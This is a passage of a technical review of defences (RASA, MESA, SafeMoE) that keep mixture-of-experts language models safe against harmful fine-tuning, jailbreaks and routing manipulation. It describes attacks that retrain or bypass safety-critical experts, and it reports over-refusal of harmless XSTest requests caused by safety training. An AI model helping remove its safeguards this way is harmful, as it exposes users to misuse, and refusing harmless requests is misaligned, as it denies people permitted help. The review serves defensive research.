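The large drops in the third column show that much of the protection from ordinary safety training depended on the new routing. RASA's protection hardly changed, so it may be less vulnerable to routing drift.

In another experiment, Liang and colleagues found that restoring the original parameters of only the repaired experts cut the harmless rate from 100% to 31%, while restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts left it at 92%. They present this as evidence that RASA repairs the right experts. But it also means that most of the protection is in a small part of the model, which an attacker with the weights could try to retrain.

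In OLMoE, 86% to 96% of the experts that RASA selected were in the bottom four layers. Kim and colleagues found the largest routing drift, and the greatest benefit from SafeMoE, in layers near the top. These findings are compatible because a jailbreak changes the wording of the input, which the lowest layers process first, while fine-tuning changes the weights. The experts that RASA identifies from jailbreaks may therefore not be the ones that matter most in harmful fine-tuning.

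RASA worked very well against jailbreak prompts. After RASA training on all three types of jailbreak, OLMoE gave harmless responses to at least 98% of the prompts and Qwen3-30B-A3B to 100%. The original Qwen model did so for only 4% to 9%. Training on one type often gave little protection against the others. On OLMoE, an attack that optimised its prompts to avoid the repaired experts succeeded 12% of the time against RASA and 60% of the time against ordinary safety training.

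The training also caused some over-refusal. Qwen's refusal rate on the harmless requests in XSTest rose from 5% to 24% after training on all three types, compared with 50% to 97% after ordinary safety training.

Liang and colleagues also tried SafeMoE against these jailbreaks. It raised the harmless rate by only 4 to 8 points, which is unsurprising for a method designed to protect models during fine-tuning. With SafeMoE, refusals of the XSTest requests rose from 5% to 23% for Qwen and from 17% to 22% for OLMoE. This is some evidence that SafeMoE can cause over-refusal, which Kim and colleagues didn't measure. The effect may be larger or smaller when a company uses SafeMoE as intended, on a customer's ordinary data.

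RASA takes little compute to apply. On OLMoE, finding the experts took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, and each training round took about four minutes on four graphics processors. The result is an ordinary set of weights that a developer can publish. It is unknown whether the protection would withstand harmful fine-tuning.

### MESA: spreading refusals over more experts

Sun and colleagues worry that a model whose refusals depend on a few experts will fail if an attacker avoids or disables those experts. Their defence, MESA, trains more experts to handle harmful requests, then adjusts the router to use them.

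The choice of experts is a compromise. Those that already run most often on harmful requests have little left to learn about safety. Rarely used experts have room to learn, but the router would have to change a great deal to activate them, and Sun and colleagues found that training them damaged general ability. MESA therefore ranks all the experts by how often they run on a mixture of safety and general data and assigns each a cost:

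$$C(f) = \frac{1}{(f + \alpha)(100 - f)^2}$$

Here $f$ is the expert's position in the ranking, from 0 for the most used to 100 for the least used, and $\alpha$ is a constant that keeps the cost finite for the most used expert. With $\alpha = 10$, for example, the cost is lowest at about position 27. It is about twice as high for the most used expert and about 20 times as high at position 90.

Sun and colleagues support the penalty on rarely used experts with a theorem, but its assumptions already contain much of the conclusion. Their upper bound on the risk of changing an expert is $p\Lambda$, where $p$ is how often the expert runs and $\Lambda$ measures how sharply errors grow when its weights change. They then assume that $\Lambda$ grows like $p^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma$ above 1. For an expert that runs 1% of the time, the bound is 10 if $\gamma$ is 1.5, but only 0.1 if $\gamma$ is 0.5.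 The experiments therefore support the penalty better than the theorem does.

MESA then reallocates responsibility for safety among the experts using optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. A KL penalty keeps the new allocation close to how the model already uses its experts, and MESA trains the experts that receive the largest allocations.

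It sets targets for the router in a similar way. For a given input, let $p$ be the original routing weights and $C_i$ the cost of using expert $i$. The target $\pi$ minimises

$$\sum_i \pi_i C_i + \varepsilon\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \Vert p)$$

which gives $\pi_i$ proportional to $p_i e^{-C_i/\varepsilon}$. Suppose the original weights on a harmful request are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), $\varepsilon$ is 1, and the costs are 1 for the first expert and 0 for the other two, which MESA has trained. The target is then about (0.36, 0.48, 0.16). The trained experts gain weight, but the first expert keeps a substantial share. A larger $\varepsilon$ would keep the target closer to the original.

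On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, ordinary supervised safety training raised the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, from 43.4% to 77.7%. It also cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, from 56.0% to 16.2%. MESA reached 90.9% on WildJailbreak and 66.1% on GSM8K. These results support Sun and colleagues' concern that training all the experts alike can damage an MoE model.

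MESA's advantage was much smaller on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model scored 97.7% on WildJailbreak with MESA and 94.4% with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that doesn't distinguish between experts. It scored 96.4% on GSM8K with either method. MESA also lowered the score on one coding test from 75.6% to 69.4%, while GRPO did not lower it. Conventional safety training can therefore work well on some MoE models.

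Sun and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested MESA against jailbreaks, disabled experts and manipulated routing. MESA withstood the loss of the five or ten most safety-critical experts better than the original model. An attack that manipulated the routing of DeepSeek-V2-Lite had a success rate of 0% against MESA and 22.7% against GRPO.

These tests come closer to harmful fine-tuning than jailbreaks do, because fine-tuning may also stop a request from reaching the usual experts. Spreading refusals over more experts should help with that problem, but fine-tuning can also change the hidden states that every expert receives, and an attacker who holds the weights can retrain the experts themselves. Sun and colleagues used two models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, that Kim and colleagues had already attacked with harmful fine-tuning. Repeating those attacks on the MESA versions would be a straightforward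 way to test whether the protection lasts.

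## Measured results on mixture-of-experts models

SafeMoE appears to be the only MoE defence that anyone has compared with other defences under harmful fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues, who designed SafeMoE, ran the comparison, so it is not independent. They compared it with four dense-model defences: SafeInstr, which adds refusals to the training data; SaLoRA, which restricts what the adapters can change; and Antidote and Safe Delta, which repair the weights after training.

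These tests used the mixed data described earlier, with 500 harmful examples among 5,500, and a learning rate of 0.0001.

### The main comparison

Each cell gives the harmfulness score, followed by task utility (Rouge-1 for summaries and exact match for queries).

| Defence | OLMoE, summaries | OLMoE, queries | Qwen1.5-MoE, summaries | Qwen1.5-MoE, queries | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, summaries | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, queries |
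|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, before fine-tuning | 0 / 31.8 | 0 / 43.0 | 3 / 36.6 | 3 / 38.4 | 0 / 34.0 | 0 / 29.6 |
| No defence | 62 / 49.3 | 64 / 58.5 | 49 / 50.4 | 37 / 70.2 | 70 / 52.0 | 72 / 70.1 |
| SafeInstr | 46 / 49.5 | 41 / 58.9 | 11 / 50.6 | 8 / 69.3 | 25 / 52.1 | 21 / 70.2 |
| SaLoRA | 24 / 48.9 | 40 / 54.5 | 28 / 48.9 | 33 / 54.9 | 66 / 50.1 | 74 / 62.0 |
| Antidote | 40 / 48.7 | 44 / 57.5 | 18 / 49.3 | 29 / 68.6 | 70 / 50.7 | 62 / 65.3 |
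| Safe Delta | 13 / 48.6 | 33 / 57.4 | 22 / 50.2 | 30 / 69.2 | 47 / 51.0 | 72 / 69.0 |
| SafeMoE | 5 / 48.9 | 17 / 59.0 | 0 / 50.6 | 1 / 69.5 | 1 / 51.0 | 4 / 69.1 |

SafeMoE had the lowest harmfulness score in all six tests, 7 to 24 points below the next-best defence. If the five defences were equally good and the tests were independent, a particular defence would come first in all six about once in 15,600 attempts. The tests aren't fully independent, because they use the same 100 requests and three models, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for SafeMoE's lead.

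The next table averages the six tests. It mixes two measures of utility, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Defence | Average harmfulness score | Average change in utility compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.0 | – |
| SaLoRA | 44.2 | −5.2 |
| Antidote | 43.8 | −1.7 |
| Safe Delta | 36.2 | −0.9 |
| SafeInstr | 25.3 | 0.0 |
| SafeMoE | 4.7 | −0.4 |

SafeInstr, the simplest of the competing defences, had the second-best average and barely reduced utility, but its results depended heavily on the model. It removed at least 64% of the harmfulness on Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. On OLMoE, it removed only 36% with queries and 26% with summaries, the lowest of the five defences.

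Since each model gave similar results on both tasks, the difference probably comes from the models or from how Kim and colleagues trained them. They gave OLMoE smaller adapters than the other two models, on two types of attention matrix instead of four. They multiplied the adapters' output by a scaling factor (α/r) of 1 for OLMoE and 4 for the others, so the same change to an adapter had a quarter of the effect in OLMoE. OLMoE is also the only one of the three without shared experts. Results from three models can't separate these explanations.

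SafeInstr might have done better on OLMoE with more refusal examples. Kim and colleagues report tuning results for SaLoRA, Antidote and Safe Delta, but not for SafeInstr, whose most obvious setting to tune is the number of these examples. OLMoE's task scores were slightly higher with SafeInstr than without a defence, so there was room to add more examples before utility became a problem.

SaLoRA reduced utility the most. Fine-tuning raised Qwen1.5-MoE's score on writing queries from 38.4 to 70.2, and SaLoRA lowered it to 54.9. That removed nearly half the benefit of fine-tuning, while the harmfulness score fell only from 37 to 33. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, SaLoRA and Safe Delta gave no protection when the task was writing queries.

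SafeMoE's weakest result was on OLMoE with queries, where the model still gave unsafe answers to 17 of the 100 requests. Preserving utility doesn't seem to have limited SafeMoE here, because accuracy was half a point higher than without a defence. Kim and colleagues used the lowest temperature that kept the loss of utility within their limit, so it was probably already the lowest in their range. Using a larger number of harmful requests for the penalty might help, as it did on summaries, but they don't report trying this on queries.

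### How the utility budget affects the ranking

Kim and colleagues limited lost utility to "1%" when tuning the competing defences, which seems to mean one point on the utility scale. One per cent of the undefended OLMoE's summarisation score would be 0.5 points, and the settings they selected for Antidote and Safe Delta lost more than that, at 0.6 and 0.7 points.

They also published results for the settings they rejected, which show how the ranking would change under other limits on utility loss. The table gives the lowest harmfulness score each defence reached on OLMoE and summaries within a given limit.

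| Defence | Loss of up to 0.5 points | Up to 1.0 | Up to 1.2 | Up to 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeInstr | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Antidote | 45 | 40 | 18 | 18 |
| SaLoRA | 24 | 24 | 17 | 17 |
| Safe Delta | 18 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| SafeMoE | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

(SafeInstr and SafeMoE have one published result each here. SafeMoE's came at a loss of 0.4 points.)

Under a budget of one Rouge-1 point, Antidote looks like a weak defence, with a score of 40, three times that of Safe Delta. With a budget of 1.2 points, it is about level with SaLoRA and not far behind Safe Delta. A difference of 0.2 points could easily come from chance in training, and few customers would notice it. Even the full 1.2 points is only 7% of what OLMoE gained from fine-tuning. The score of 40 is therefore not enough to show that Antidote fails on MoE models.

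The limit on loss changes how the other defences rank against one another but doesn't put any of them ahead of SafeMoE. Increasing Safe Delta's loss from 0.7 to 1.8 points lowered its harmfulness score by only one point, so a higher limit probably wouldn't have closed the gap with SafeMoE.

The results for OLMoE and queries follow a different pattern. Each cell shows the utility loss in points, then the harmfulness score, for one of the three settings Kim and colleagues tried.

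| Defence | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaLoRA | 4.9 / 48 | 4.0 / 40 | 4.9 / 25 |
| Antidote | 1.0 / 44 | 1.7 / 36 | 1.8 / 40 |
| Safe Delta | 1.1 / 52 | 1.1 / 38 | 1.1 / 33 |

Only one of these nine settings, one for Antidote, met the one-point limit. Kim and colleagues evidently relaxed the limit where a defence couldn't meet it. SaLoRA exceeded it in five of the six main tests and Antidote in four, so these two defences had more leeway than SafeMoE used.

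In another respect, the tuning may have put Safe Delta at a disadvantage. On queries, its harmfulness score fell from 52 to 33 across the three settings with no change in utility. Kim and colleagues report no further settings in the same direction, so Safe Delta's best score on this task could be lower than 33. They describe the tuning as extensive, but three settings are few for a method whose results vary this much.

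### Two scores for SaLoRA

The preprint is inconsistent about which SaLoRA setting was selected for OLMoE and queries. The main comparison gives a harmfulness score of 40 and a utility of 54.5, which match setting 2 above. But the tuning results mark setting 3 as selected, with a harmfulness score of 25 and a utility of 53.6.

Neither setting meets the one-point budget, so the stated rule doesn't show which one Kim and colleagues intended. Setting 2 loses the least utility, and setting 3 has the lowest harmfulness score. SaLoRA ranks behind Safe Delta, which scored 33, if its harmfulness score is 40, but it would be SafeMoE's best rival on this task with a score of 25. Even then, its harmfulness score would be higher than SafeMoE's and its utility score more than 5 points lower.

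The published conference material doesn't settle the question. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version by Kim and colleagues repeats the preprint's headline figures: the harmfulness score on OLMoE fell from 62 to 5, utility dropped by no more than 1%, and training took about 2% longer. Their conference slides chart the same four rival methods without exact scores. Anyone who cites SaLoRA's result on this task should give both figures.

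### Results on a second set of requests

Kim and colleagues also tested the models fine-tuned on summaries with requests from HEx-PHI. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses.

| Model | Aligned, before fine-tuning | No defence | SafeInstr | SaLoRA | Antidote | Safe Delta | SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.3 | 79.7 | 52.0 | 39.3 | 53.3 | 21.7 | 6.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 8.7 | 33.0 | 13.3 | 34.7 | 24.7 | 28.7 | 10.0 |
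| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.7 | 83.0 | 31.0 | 64.7 | 68.0 | 41.0 | 3.3 |

The ranking of the defences on each model is almost the same as with JailbreakBench. The only change is that SafeInstr and Antidote swap places on OLMoE, where they are 1.3 points apart. The choice of requests therefore affects the ranking much less than the choice of model does. With both sets of requests, SafeInstr is the best rival on Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and Safe Delta is the best rival on OLMoE.

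Effect sizes are less stable. SaLoRA lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's JailbreakBench score from 49 to 28 but had no effect on its HEx-PHI score.

SafeMoE's lead over SafeInstr also shrinks on Qwen1.5-MoE, to 3.3 points. All the scores are consistent with a test of 300 requests, which would mean 30 unsafe responses with SafeMoE and 40 with SafeInstr. That difference could be due to chance, so SafeInstr may protect this model nearly as well as SafeMoE does.

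The JailbreakBench and HEx-PHI results suggest that SafeMoE returns a model to about its original level of safety, rather than making it safer than it was before fine-tuning. With SafeMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE scored 0 on JailbreakBench and 10.0 on HEx-PHI, compared with 3 and 8.7 as originally aligned. DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 1 and 3.3 with SafeMoE, compared with 0 and 5.7 as originally aligned. The differences are small, and each model scored lower with SafeMoE on one benchmark and higher on the other.

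Kim and colleagues also broke down the JailbreakBench results by type of request. Without a defence, the three models were especially likely to comply with requests about fraud and privacy. SafeMoE reduced unsafe responses in every category, but the 100 requests were spread over ten categories, so differences between categories are very uncertain.

### Training time and full fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues measured how much time each defence added to fine-tuning OLMoE on summaries. Ordinary fine-tuning with adapters took an average of 809 seconds on one GPU over ten runs.

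| Defence | Extra time | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Antidote | 6 seconds | 0.70% |
| SafeInstr | 16 seconds | 1.98% |
| SafeMoE | 17 seconds | 2.13% |
| Safe Delta | 52 seconds | 6.45% |
| SaLoRA | 748 seconds | 92.41% |

SaLoRA nearly doubled the time because it has to calculate a starting point for the adapters before training begins.

These percentages depend on the size of the job. SafeMoE applies its penalty once per pass through the data, so the extra time in seconds should stay about the same for a smaller dataset. With 500 examples instead of 5,500, ordinary training would take about 74 seconds, and SafeMoE's 17 seconds would add 23%. If SaLoRA's preparation took as long as before, it would take about ten times as long as the training. For a service with many small jobs, the extra seconds per job are therefore more useful for planning than the percentages.

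SafeMoE also worked when Kim and colleagues updated all of OLMoE's parameters on the summarisation data. With SafeMoE, the harmfulness score was 2 instead of 58, and utility was 51.0 instead of 50.4.

In this experiment, training could change the experts themselves, which the adapters in the main tests left untouched. Kim and colleagues conclude that preventing routing drift is enough to protect the model even then, and that routing is central to its safety. The result shows that SafeMoE can work in full fine-tuning, but it is weaker evidence that preventing routing drift is what protected the model, because the correction steps also updated every parameter and could have preserved refusals in other ways. The experiment covered one model and one task, and Kim and colleagues report no results for other defences in this setting.

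### Five larger models

Kim and colleagues attacked their larger models with harmful data alone, so they measured general ability instead of task utility, using MMLU-Redux. They compressed each weight in Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral-8x22B to four bits to save memory.

| Model | Harmfulness: aligned | No defence | SafeMoE | MMLU-Redux: aligned | No defence | SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 84 | 7 | 85.4 | 77.5 | 79.6 |
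| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 | 89.6 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 83 | 2 | 83.3 | 80.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 79 | 3 | 90.4 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7 | 78 | 8 | 78.9 | 66.5 | 78.4 |

SafeMoE brought every model's harmfulness score to within 5 points of its original level. The models come from five developers, have between 21 and 141 billion parameters, and use between one and eight experts per token, so this result is the best evidence that the method works across different designs.

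SafeMoE also preserved much of Mixtral's general ability, which fell by 12 points without a defence. Kim and colleagues suggest that SafeMoE keeps the model from overfitting to the harmful examples. The benefit was smaller for gpt-oss-20b, which lost almost 8 points without a defence and almost 6 with SafeMoE. For the other three models, the defended and undefended scores differ by less than the margin of error, which is about 3 points on 570 questions.

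These tests include no other defences, so although they show that SafeMoE works much better than no defence on recent models, they don't show whether it works better than SafeInstr or Safe Delta. That comparison would have been informative because SafeInstr's performance varied so much among the three smaller models.

The tests also don't show how well these models can learn under SafeMoE the new task a customer pays for. MMLU-Redux measures only how much a model has kept of what it already knew. The only evidence on learning new tasks comes from the three smaller models.

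Scores for different models are not strictly comparable either, because Kim and colleagues used different system prompts when they measured harmfulness. OLMoE's prompt described it as "helpful and harmless", while gpt-oss-20b's described it only as helpful. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's prompt told it to refuse questions about security and privacy. These differences don't affect comparisons between defences on the same model, but they could make some models look more or less vulnerable than others.

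### Defences missing from the comparison

Kim and colleagues list 13 existing defences in their slides and tested four of them. They tested none of the four alignment-stage methods on the list (Vaccine, RepNoise, Booster and VAA). They also did not test Lisa or Safe LoRA, although a fine-tuning service could use either.

SafeGrad may be the most important defence missing from the comparison with SafeMoE. In Yi and colleagues' tests on a dense model, SafeGrad's average harmfulness score was 4.0, compared with 22.8 for SafeInstr. That lead is similar in size to SafeMoE's lead on MoE models, so SafeMoE has not yet been compared with the strongest dense-model defences.

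Applying SafeGrad to MoE models would also test the theory behind SafeMoE. SafeGrad is designed to preserve the aligned model's output probabilities on harmful requests, and SafeMoE its routing. If SafeGrad protected MoE models as well as SafeMoE does, there would be little reason to think that they need a defence aimed at the router.

The published tests also cover only some of the conditions a service would encounter. Kim and colleagues don't report varying the learning rate, which strongly affected several defences for dense models. They ran all their published variations on OLMoE with a summarisation task, so they may have designed SafeMoE partly around that case. The other five results in the main comparison are therefore better evidence of how SafeMoE performs on a new model or task.

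### Tests by other groups

No outside group appears to have repeated the main comparison. Several later papers discuss SafeMoE, but they test it under different conditions or not at all. *RASA* includes it as a baseline against jailbreak prompts, which SafeMoE wasn't designed to stop. Meng and colleagues classify it as a router-level defence but report no test of it under malicious fine-tuning. Their results for SEAL on Qwen1.5-MoE can't substitute for such a test, because their experiment is too different from Kim and colleagues' to compare. The undefended model complied with 86.9% of requests after Meng and colleagues' attack and with at most 49% after Kim and colleagues' attack.

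The closest thing to an outside test is *RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used an attack that retrains a small number of experts and leaves the routing largely unchanged. An attack counted as successful only if the response was harmful and coherent and scored at least 4 out of 5 for relevance and detail, a stricter standard than Kim and colleagues'.

| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | With SafeMoE |
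|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 61.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 71.5% | 53.5% |
| OLMoE | 50.5% | 40.5% |
| Average | 61.2% | 46.2% |

SafeMoE removed only a quarter of the successful attacks, a far smaller share than in Kim and colleagues' tests. The attack falls outside the situation SafeMoE was designed for, so this result doesn't contradict theirs. Customers of a fine-tuning service normally can't choose which parameters to train, and someone who holds the weights can but would train without SafeMoE.

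The result weakens the claim that stable routing is enough to keep a model safe. Zhang and colleagues argue that SafeMoE protects the route to the experts but not the experts themselves, so harmful requests still reach experts that the attack has changed. In almost all of Kim and colleagues' tests, the experts couldn't change because the adapters were only in the attention matrices. The exception was the full fine-tuning of OLMoE. SafeMoE remained effective there, but the training didn't target particular experts, and 91% of the data was ordinary summaries.

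A service that trains only attention adapters can therefore rely on Kim and colleagues' results more than a service that also trains the experts can. Adapters inside the experts are a common option for MoE models, and testing SafeMoE with such adapters on the usual mixture of task data and harmful examples would fill the gap between the two studies.
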